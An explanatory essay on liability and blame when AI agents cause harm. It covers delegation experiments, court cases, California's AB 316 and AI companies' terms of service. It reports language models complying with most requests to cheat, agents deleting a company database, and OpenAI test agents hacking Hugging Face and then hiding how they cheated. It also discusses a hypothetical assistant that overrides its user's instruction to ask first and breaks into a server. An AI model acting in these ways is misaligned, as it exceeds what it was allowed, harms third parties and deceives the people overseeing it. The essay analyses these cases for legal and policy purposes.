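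The reason it worked is also less clear. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions reduce the discomfort people feel when cheating makes them see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. They asked participants about their moral emotions after each study but found no clear pattern in the answers.

### Asking a language model

People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary sentences, which can be as precise as a rule or as vague as the dial. In a third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, both for a human agent and for a machine. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. That share is close to the one for explicit rules and far below the one for the dial, but independent raters put it at 40%.

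The writers didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a fourth study, participants earned money from a sorting task and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%, a real but small difference.

The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents fully carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for outright cheating, depending on the task, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. A principal who wants an employee to do something dishonest may have to persuade her, and risks her refusing or telling someone, whereas these models usually complied.

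The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the agents people use now. Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings. In the die-roll task, a general reminder about honesty did not stop most of the models from cheating. In the tax task, the same reminder made all of them except Llama mostly honest, provided it came at the end of the principal's instructions. Ending the instructions with a flat ban on misreporting worked best in both tasks, but a principal who hopes the agent will cheat is unlikely to write one. The results about vague goals should stay relevant for longer, since they come from what the human participants chose to ask for.

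### Does the excuse work on other people?

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether people forgive a principal more readily when a machine fails than when a person does. They had 149 participants at a German university solve ten visual puzzles. Each participant then chose whether another person's bonus would depend on the participant's own answers or on an agent's. For some, the agent was another participant. For the rest, it was an algorithm programmed to make mistakes as often as the people in the room. The other person got no bonus if a randomly chosen answer was wrong.

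The person affected could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (four euros), and stated in advance what they would do in each case. On average they gave a reward in every case, even after failure, so the only penalty was a smaller reward.

| Agent and result | Reward for using one's own answers | Reward for delegating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agent, wrong answer | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
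| Algorithm, wrong answer | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |
| Human agent, right answer | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 |
| Algorithm, right answer | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 |

Only the 4.43 was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that principals can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The study compared delegators with non-delegators separately for each kind of agent, and did not test whether delegating helped more with an algorithm than with a person. A significant benefit with one and not the other doesn't show that the two benefits differ. Participants also gave 3.22 units more to people who delegated to an algorithm that got the answer right. That difference could be due to chance, but it is not much smaller than the 4.43-unit difference. Participants may have thought that using the algorithm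 was sensible, rather than treating it as an excuse for failure.

These delegators had also done nothing wrong. They were trying to earn money for someone else and picked an agent that made a mistake. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied people who had behaved selfishly. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4 recommending one of these options. Then 633 American evaluators learned what kind of advice each decision-maker had received and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

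Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points to punish someone who was selfish without any advice. They spent less if an adviser had recommended the selfish option, at 4.35 points when the adviser was a person and 4.33 when it was an AI. They spent more when someone ignored advice to be generous, at 6.21 points for a person's advice and 6.03 for an AI's. Whether the adviser was human made no detectable difference to the punishment.

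Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 to 100. When a selfish decision-maker had followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned 37.8 points to a human adviser and 35.7 to an AI. They therefore held people who followed an AI slightly more responsible than those who followed a person, but didn't punish them more.

Leib and colleagues suggest that evaluators may not have cared enough about the difference to pay for it, or that the difference was too small to affect punishment. Both seem plausible for a gap of two points out of 100. The two measures also differed, because evaluators rated the adviser's responsibility against the decision-maker's but could punish only the decision-maker. Leib and colleagues treat the responsibility ratings as exploratory, but the mismatch is still a reason to be cautious about experiments that only ask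 for ratings of imagined cases, since a small change in what people say about responsibility may not change how much they punish the principal.

Advice leaves the final decision with the person who receives it, which seems to matter a lot. The next table compares punishment for selfish outcomes with and without a go-between in two of these experiments. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the games and the prices of punishment differed.

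| What the decision-maker did | Punishment without a go-between | Punishment with one | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let another person decide (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 4.27 | 1.31 | 69% |
| Let a die decide (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 4.64 | 2.98 | 36% |
| Followed a person's advice (Leib and colleagues) | 5.41 | 4.35 | 20% |
| Followed an AI's advice (Leib and colleagues) | 5.41 | 4.33 | 20% |

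An autonomous agent does more than advise when it makes the selfish choice itself. If people see it as something between a person and a die, its principal might escape between a third and two-thirds of the punishment. This estimate is a guess, and it would not apply to a principal whose instructions made the bad result likely from the start.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) suggests that people may resent an unfair decision even when it comes from a language model. The study used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. People appeared to object to a model deciding the split for someone, but not to a model judging whether a split was fair. The paper concludes that a principal cannot simply shift blame to the machine, because the people affected may still react emotionally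 to what it does.

### When delegation makes people more cooperative

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) found signs that groups acting through machines do better at protecting a common interest, which suggests that delegating doesn't always make it easier to be selfish. Their game resembles a group of countries trying to prevent a climate disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can put zero, two or four units into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it.

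Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when each player had to choose one of five ready-made agents, and seven of eight when players customised their own. The agents followed simple rules, such as always contributing two units, or contributing only when the others had given little. Participants saw them labelled with letters, with no hint about which were generous. Participants chose fewer agents that never contributed, and more that always contributed the maximum, than a model based on human play had predicted.

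With so few groups, two more successes among the human players would nearly have closed the gap. The explanation is still reasonable, because someone who plays round by round may start generously and then hold back after seeing others give less. An agent follows its rule to the end, so the principal can't give in to temptation or take revenge halfway through.

This benefit may come from planning ahead and have little to do with machines. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe experiments by de Melo and others in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent to act for them. People behaved just as fairly when they only had to state in advance what they would do in every situation.

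The game also differs from the die-roll task in ways that favour cooperation. Participants who let the program lie about a die earned more money and risked nothing, whereas players who sent a selfish agent into the collective game made everyone, including themselves, more likely to lose. Each agent also followed a definite rule, which left players less room to be vague than the dial did. People are therefore most likely to behave worse through an agent when someone else bears the loss and the instructions leave the method open.

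Mixed groups of three people and three agents did no better than all-human groups, with 11 of the 16 mixed groups reaching the target. In the five that failed, 12 of the 15 human players thought that people had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. This is a small sample, but the answers suggest that people can blame machines unfairly.

### Do people delegate in order to avoid blame?

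The clearest evidence of motive comes from students in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, who delegated about three times as often once someone could punish them. Little else had changed, so many of them must have delegated to avoid punishment. But that can't be the only reason people delegate, because a few did so when no one could punish them. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Gawn and Innes in which merely having the option to delegate made dictators less generous. Some who would have shared the money if they had to decide for themselves let a delegate decide instead. This looks more like an attempt to avoid guilt than punishment.

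However, people who keep a decision are sometimes more selfish than those who delegate it. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, co-written by Kujal, principals chose in each round whether to divide the money themselves or leave it to an agent, and they kept the decision nearly half the time. Recipients got less from principals who kept the decision than from agents. Principals who delegated in most rounds also transferred more on average than those who rarely delegated. People who want to keep all the money may prefer to decide themselves because an agent might give some of it away.

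The evidence that people choose machines to avoid blame is weaker. Köbis and colleagues predicted that participants would delegate more when they could use training examples or the dial, because these made it easier to deny having asked for a lie. But about half delegated, whichever method they were offered. Many took advantage of vagueness when they had it, but they did not seek it out. Feier and colleagues similarly found that 56% of participants delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants were more likely to delegate if they thought they had got more puzzles wrong, which is a good reason to let someone else's answers count.

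After trying the task themselves and instructing both kinds of agent, 74% of the participants in Köbis and colleagues' third and fourth studies said they would rather do it themselves in future than delegate it, including most of those who had cheated. Most participants in the collective game also said they would prefer to play for themselves next time, although the groups that used agents had done better.

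In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. The principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Hamman and colleagues saw the same behaviour in principals who picked the least generous agents. It may matter more as people choose between many AI agents based on their record of results, because that record may not show how an agent got them.

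Delegation can harm someone else even if the principal doesn't want any of this. In *Delegated Social Responsibility* (2026), an experiment with human agents, principals set targets that respected ethical limits, but on average the agents still took money from a third party. Most firms presumably use AI agents to save time or money, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that PocketOS adopted a coding agent to have something to blame. But once the database was gone, he could still blame the agent. Experiments in which people choose an agent beforehand can't show how many principals would think of that excuse only afterwards.

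## Does the law accept the answer that the agent did it?

Blaming the agent may soften other people's anger, but a principal may also have to defend itself in court. A judge decides whether the person suing has proved what a particular legal rule requires, which often isn't blameworthiness. A principal's lack of control is a good answer under some rules and irrelevant under others.

### Carelessness

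Negligence comes closest to ordinary ideas about blame. The claimant (the person suing) must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The defendant can't answer this claim by saying "I couldn't control what the agent did", because the claimant can trace the harm to an earlier choice that the defendant did control.

Principals do better by arguing that they could not have foreseen the harm. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), records discussions among more than 20 members of the country's legal community. It explains that courts generally excuse a defendant who could not have foreseen any harm to the claimant, or who could have foreseen only a different type of harm, but not one who merely failed to foresee how the harm would happen.

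The best-known example is a Scottish case from 1963, Hughes v Lord Advocate. Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and an eight-year-old boy knocked one of the lamps into the hole. The lamp caused an explosion that nobody could have expected, and the boy fell in and was severely burned. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could foresee that a lamp might burn a child. For the same reason, if a car-rental business had sued PocketOS for negligence, PocketOS could hardly have defended itself by saying it didn't know what its token could do.

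The line between the type of harm and the way it happens is not always clear. One view in IMDA's group was that a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts could be liable even if it never imagined a theft, because it could foresee that the agent might cause financial losses. This stretches the idea of a type of harm a long way, because a company that expects some bad trades expects to lose its own or its clients' money and has no particular reason to expect strangers to lose theirs.

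Even a careless principal may win if the claimant can't prove what went wrong. The cause might lie in the model's training, the software around it or the user's instructions, and developers may keep details of the training and software secret. Some members of IMDA's group thought courts could handle this as they do other complicated evidence. Others thought a claimant would find it nearly impossible to identify the fault.

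### Employees with ends of their own

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. It can't defend itself by saying that it had no control over the particular act, or even that it had forbidden the act. In an English case from 1862, a London bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival anyway, and the company had to pay for the damage because he had been doing its business, though in a forbidden way.

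An employer is not vicariously liable if the employee stops doing the job to pursue their own ends, or goes on "a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in 1834. An auditor at Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court decided that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the auditor had been pursuing a personal vendetta against the company.

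An AI agent that breaks its instructions is usually more like the bus driver. The agent at PocketOS deleted the volume while trying to finish its task. A harder case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents through a cybersecurity test. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony from Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR that about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He also said that the agents spent days trying to hide how they had cheated. This concealment looks more like the auditor's behaviour. But the agents were cheating on a test that OpenAI had given them, and it is hard to find a private purpose unrelated to that test.

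However, vicarious liability may not cover AI agents. The rule makes an employer liable for a wrong that someone else committed, and an AI agent can't commit a wrong in the legal sense because it is not a legal person. A court could extend the rule by asking whether a human employee would have committed a wrong by doing the same thing. Courts that do this should be wary of keeping the frolic exception, because victims can't sue the software instead, as the Morrisons staff could have sued the auditor.

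### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The authority that the principal gives can cover actions that nobody spelled out. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss says only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although the postal service would have charged $75. The boss probably has to reimburse the full amount, because the assistant could reasonably believe that the instruction allowed the expense.

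Desai and Riedl think it would be a mistake to apply these rules directly to AI agents, even though both humans and software are called "agents". Human agents consent to the relationship, whereas software acts because someone built it and someone else switched it on. Human agents also have reasons to stay within their authority, because if they exceed it, they may lose their pay, become personally liable for a deal or owe the principal damages. Software has no money to lose and does not fear a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl also worry that treating software as a legal agent could lead to treating it as a legal person, which might shield its owners from liability.

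They would rather use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They put much of their trust in application programming interfaces, which determine what commands one program will accept from another. An agent can't buy anything from a shop whose software refuses the order. But an interface only stops what its designers thought to stop, and Railway's accepted the command that deleted PocketOS's data.

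Law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin are more willing to use the analogy. They accept that AI programs have no intentions of their own, but think the law should treat them as if they intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. The aim is still to decide which people or companies should be responsible. Desai and Riedl object that this way of talking encourages readers to see human abilities in software.

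In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) makes a more practical argument for the analogy. A company is liable for false statements by writers it hires and must honour contracts that its human agents sign. If it could avoid these obligations by using software, it would have a reason to replace its staff with AI systems, which would be cheaper and also free it from liability for their mistakes.

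The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Consent and the fear of punishment matter between a principal and an agent, but Schneier is mainly concerned with what the principal owes to outsiders. A legislature can make a company pay outsiders for its agent's mistakes without pretending that the agent agreed to anything. Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) describes a similar position. Allen and Gamper reject legal personality for AI systems, but also think it too simple to call them "mere tools". They argue that liability must ultimately fall on people or organisations.

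### Contracts that no person reviewed

Principals have little chance of escaping a contract by saying that software made it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. It lets two "electronic agents" form a binding contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed what they did. Leah, whose purchasing agent agreed to buy a cello within her £900 limit, could not have cancelled the deal just because she hadn't seen it first.

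The law is less clear about what should happen when software makes a deal that no sensible person would have made. The leading case is Quoine v B2C2, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, which cut its system off from outside market prices. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades on the ground of mistake. That argument required B2C2 to have known about the mistake, but only two computers were involved when the trades were made.

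The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He knew of no mistake then, so the trades stood. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have thought they resulted from a serious error.

The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed rules, because the programmer has in effect decided in advance what it will do. But a language-model agent may make a deal that neither its programmer nor its user ever considered. IMDA warns that principals might use this to disown deals by arguing that the agent behaved unexpectedly. The dissenting judge's test doesn't require a court to establish the programmer's state of mind, but it makes contracts less certain, since a trader can't be sure which bargains a court will later find unreasonable. Under either test, "my agent agreed to it" is a poor reason to cancel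 an ordinary deal, because the principal would need to show that the other side knew, or should have known, that something had gone wrong.

### Defective products and dangerous things

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. A developer therefore can't defend itself by showing that it had no control over what its agent did on a customer's computer. But the claimant has to show a defect, and one bad result may not prove one. An agent that deletes live data during a routine task looks defective, but it is harder to say whether an agent is defective if it makes one strange purchase in a million and a human assistant might do worse.

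The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but would have excessive difficulty proving it because the technology is so complex.

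Under the directive, a manufacturer can still generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict this defence. The directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, mainly injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. It would not have helped PocketOS recover the cost of losing a business database, and it would not help Marek, because his lost £300 deposit was a purely financial loss.

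The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. Under it, if people suing over an AI system proved fault and met certain other conditions, the court would have presumed that the fault caused what the system did, unless the defendant showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with claims outside the Product Liability Directive must therefore rely on each country's own rules about fault, including who has to prove what.

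Some strict liability applies to activities and things that aren't defective. In Rylands v Fletcher (1868), a mill owner's new reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. Some members of IMDA's group saw a useful resemblance between escaping water and an agent that does something unexpected. Others were reluctant to call AI agents dangerous, as the rule would require.

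In ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), the software company lawyer Jack Nelson says that someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked is responsible for what it does, though he hesitates to call AI models tigers. The traditional rule in English and American law is stricter, because the keeper of a tiger must pay for the people it mauls even if the cage was securely locked. A dog's owner usually has to pay without proof of carelessness only if they knew the dog was dangerous.

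*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to sort AI systems the way medieval English law sorted animals. New York City's business chatbot, which told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, would be like a harmless dog whose owner must put things right. A system that controls a vehicle would be like a dangerous dog, whose owner faces stricter rules. A system with no accountable owner would be a fox if it posed little risk and a wolf if it posed a lot.

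Farrar uses OpenAI's agents as an example of a wolf. That seems wrong, because everyone knows who built them and who set them to work. If a dog counted as a wolf whenever it got loose, owners would have a better defence the more control they lost.

### An airline and a search engine

Heckman and Wobbrock reported that legal defences of the form "But my agent did it" had already failed by 1999. Two recent defendants tried versions of the same defence and also failed.

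In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The correct rule, on another page of the same website, did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

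Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. As Desai and Riedl recount, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". That was the tribunal's description of the argument, and Air Canada may never have put it so boldly. In 2024 the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and it awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

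Air Canada's argument would have been bad even if a human employee had given the wrong answer, since employers are routinely liable for what their staff tell customers. The decision is therefore less important than people sometimes suggest. It does not bind other courts, and the airline could easily have foreseen that its chatbot might answer a question about fares wrongly. A company whose agent did something nobody had imagined would have a better argument.

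In the second case, a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for false statements in the summaries its AI writes above search results. Schneier reports that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. It held that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

Search engines have traditionally been able to say they only help people find what others have written. Google's AI system rewrites that material and may add mistakes of its own, so the company can't easily pass responsibility to the websites it draws on. It also can't say it had no warning, since Schneier cites tests from earlier in 2026 that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries. Google can therefore expect a great many summaries to be wrong, even if it doesn't know which ones.

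Both defendants lost over statements that their systems made to the public in the company's name and on its website. Judges can attribute such statements to a company without deciding whether the company could have foreseen or prevented each one. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server is harder to describe as speaking for its principal.

### California's ban on the excuse

California prohibits this defense under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

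AB 316 matters most for causation. A defendant can sometimes escape liability because another person's independent act came between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. If a firm leaves a gate unlocked and an arsonist walks in, a court may decide that the arsonist was the real cause of the fire. AB 316 stops a company from using its own agent's actions as this kind of defense.

A defendant can still offer evidence that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The claimant still has to prove everything the underlying rule requires. In a negligence case, a company barred from saying "the AI did it on its own" can therefore say "no reasonable company would have expected this", and may call the same engineers to explain why. Judges will have to decide when evidence about foreseeability is the banned defence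 in different words.

The first major test may be a lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It is asking for an order to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

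LASST relies on a California computer-crime law against knowingly accessing someone's computer system without permission, or causing someone else to access it. It cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents did the hacking. This approach has at least two problems. Removing that defence doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI acted "knowingly". AB 316 also applies to cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed the plaintiff, but the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's, so the nonprofit will probably have to persuade the court that AB 316 applies at all.

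### When everyone was careful

Singapore's product liability rules are narrow and do not cover losses from AI, and the country has taken neither California's approach nor the European Union's. Most members of IMDA's group thought judges could deal with many cases by adapting existing law, especially contract and negligence. The paper makes no policy recommendations, but it tests this view on a hypothetical case that shows where the excuse that the agent did it might succeed.

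Alice uses a personal assistant agent from company Y. She keeps her contact and credit card details in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z. Whenever she gives the agent a new task, she tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or important. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that moment, so the agent can't open the document and hacks into Z's servers to get it. The attack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, which criminals use to steal some customers' identities.

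The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack important enough to ask Alice about, but it judged that she was asleep and that the class might fill up before she woke.

Z and its customers would find it hard to win a negligence claim against anyone. Alice had given sensible instructions, and there might be little point in using the agent if she had to watch it all night. Y had warned its users that the agent might do unexpected things, though the group worried about letting companies escape liability by disclaiming every risk. Y also had no direct relationship with Z's customers, and courts hesitate to impose a duty of care to everyone. The developer may have tested the model and built in reasonable safeguards.

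The agent's written reasoning also suggests that better instructions would have made no difference, since the agent noticed Alice's instructions and overrode them. But such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision, so a court should not treat it as a witness statement. Finally, a defendant could argue that nobody would expect an assistant that makes restaurant bookings to hack servers.

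Some members of the group replied that people already know AI agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who uses one has foreseen that it may act in ways they can't predict. But IMDA notes that foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless the claimant could identify a defined type of harm.

That has since become easier. IMDA published its paper in May 2026. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and ABC News reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed that their own models hacked other organisations. A developer that released Alice's agent today could hardly say it had never thought of hacking. Alice might still be able to say so, since courts would probably expect less of an ordinary user than of a company that builds agents.

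If Alice and the companies were all careful, Z and its customers might have to bear their own losses. The group disagreed about whether to prevent this by making developers and deployers pay regardless of fault. Some members thought such a rule would spare victims a long technical dispute. Others feared open-ended liability or suggested limiting the rule to high-risk uses.

### Crimes that nobody intended

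The excuse works best in criminal law, where prosecutors usually have to prove something about the defendant's state of mind. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems, as some agents have done, would be committing a crime, but it is harder to say whether anyone has committed a crime when software breaks in without anyone's instructions. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, traces the problem to the law's assumption that a human intended the break-in.

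Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned in autumn 2026 that an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that autumn that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's agents, the result would read like a criminal indictment that included a confession.

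Ohm's comparison shows how serious the agents' behaviour was, but replacing "AI agent" with "employee" also adds an intent that may otherwise be missing. An employee can intend to break into a computer, and American courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits at work partly for the company's benefit. When an AI agent breaks in, there may be no person whose intent the court can attribute to the company.

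Prosecutors could instead try to prove recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. This has become easier as incidents have accumulated. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. After several incidents, he would treat the next one as at least "knowing".

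Kajunju's argument seems to prove recklessness better than knowledge. A company may know that agents sometimes break out of tests without knowing that one is doing so now. Under the federal hacking law, recklessness is relevant to the damage someone does after breaking in, but the break-in itself must be intentional, so a reckless company may not have committed this crime. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to current law for a charge over these hacks.

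Other crimes do not require intention. If a company recklessly let an agent control dangerous machinery and someone died, prosecutors might be able to charge the people responsible with manslaughter. Weil's warning therefore applies better to hacking than to killing. It would also be too broad if he meant to include civil lawsuits. Liu reports that Ohm, at the same Senate hearing, said negligence, product liability and laws against unfair or deceptive business practices might already apply to AI companies, though he still wanted clearer legislation. In *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, LaCasse describes one bill that would create new penalties for developers whose agents hack.

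Complicity does not fill the gap either. An accomplice is guilty of helping someone else commit a crime, but an AI agent can't commit a crime, and an accomplice normally has to intend to help. Under a related rule, someone who deliberately uses an innocent go-between to commit a crime, such as an unsuspecting courier given a bomb to deliver, is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. This rule would apply to a user who tells an agent to hack a bank, but not to one who asks it to book a class and wakes up to find that it has attacked a server. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) likewise concludes from a recent federal appeals ruling that an AI agent can't violate hacking law, but its user might.

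| What someone at the company did | Is it a crime under the federal hacking law? |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to break in | Yes, because the agent was their instrument |
| Saw the agent breaking in and let it continue | Possibly, though prosecutors would have to show that the person intentionally caused the access and did more than fail to stop it |
| Turned off the monitoring to avoid confirming a strong suspicion | Possibly, because US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though prosecutors must still prove intentional access |
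| Knew that agents sometimes break out, and ran them with weak safeguards | Probably not, because recklessness about a break-in is not the same as intending one |
| Took sensible precautions and was surprised | No |

Prosecutors may not test the uncertain cases soon. In September 2026, FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models with intent to commit a crime. That would leave out every company that has so far said its agents hacked someone by accident.

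## How do developers, deployers and users pass responsibility to one another?

When an AI agent causes a loss, companies use their terms of service and later statements to shape who seems responsible, long before any court rules. Most people who lose something this way will never sue. They are more likely to check the terms they agreed to or read what the company said afterwards.

### What users agree to

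In late 2025, the consumer terms of the largest AI companies left users with most of the risk of using an agent. Anthropic's terms were the most explicit. Users accepted responsibility for all "Actions", the term for things Claude does on their behalf, while acknowledging that these might not "operate as you intended".

OpenAI's terms made users responsible for "Content", meaning both what they type and what the system produces. That definition covers text, such as an essay, more easily than an action, such as a purchase, though OpenAI could argue that an order an agent sends to a shop is also something the system produced. Microsoft told people to use Copilot "at your own risk".

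The companies also offered their services "as is", a lawyer's phrase for declining to promise that a product works, and limited what a customer could recover if it didn't. These were the usual limits in the American versions:

| Company | The most a consumer could recover | For someone who had paid $20 a month for a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or the last 12 months' payments, whichever is more | $240 |
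| Anthropic | $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is more | $120 |
| Google | $200 or the last 12 months' payments, whichever is more | $240 |

Someone whose agent emptied their savings account would get back roughly the price of the subscription. The law overrides some of these limits on liability. For example, a British business can't use its terms to escape liability for a death or injury that its negligence caused, and the European Union's new product liability rules don't let manufacturers contract out of them.

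A limit of this kind also binds only the people who agreed to it. Marek, who lost his deposit after Leah's agent forged a receipt, never accepted the developer's terms, so they can't reduce whatever the developer may owe him. Companies deal with outsiders like Marek through indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's costs if a third party sues. OpenAI and Google asked for these from businesses, but not from private consumers. Google's indemnity covered claims over a business's unlawful use or breach of the terms. OpenAI's was broader, covering claims arising from the business's use of the service. If a small firm's customer sued OpenAI over harm caused by the firm's agent, the firm might have to pay OpenAI's legal bill.

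Developers sometimes indemnify their customers too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all promised to protect many of their paying business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. They can't be sure what a model will produce for every customer, so they have accepted responsibility for something they only partly control, presumably because large customers were reluctant to buy without the promise. The standard indemnities don't cover a customer whose database is deleted by an agent.

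### Why each party can point to another

In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) gives an example in which every party has a defense. An employee asks an agent to deal with a customer's complaint, but wants only a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email. The agent's developer has set it to send messages without asking. The agent emails private information to the wrong person.

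The employee can say that she never asked the agent to send anything. The employer can say that an agent for handling complaints needs records and email, and that it didn't expect the agent to send a draft. The developer can say that it didn't choose which records the agent could read. All three statements are true, but the leak required the behaviour the developer had shaped, the access the deployer had given and the task the user had set.

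In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) explain why contracts don't easily settle such disputes. A common principle in the economics of law is to put liability on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Users often can't tell whether an agent has a defect, and even those who can may be unable to change how it works, which is a reason to hold the provider liable. But providers can't anticipate everything customers will do with an agent, and don't want to take on a risk they can't measure.

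The easiest precaution also differs from one part of an accident to the next. In Brinsa's example, the developer could have added a confirmation step for all its customers at once, and the employer could have withheld the records that this job didn't need, so each can call the other's precaution the obvious one.

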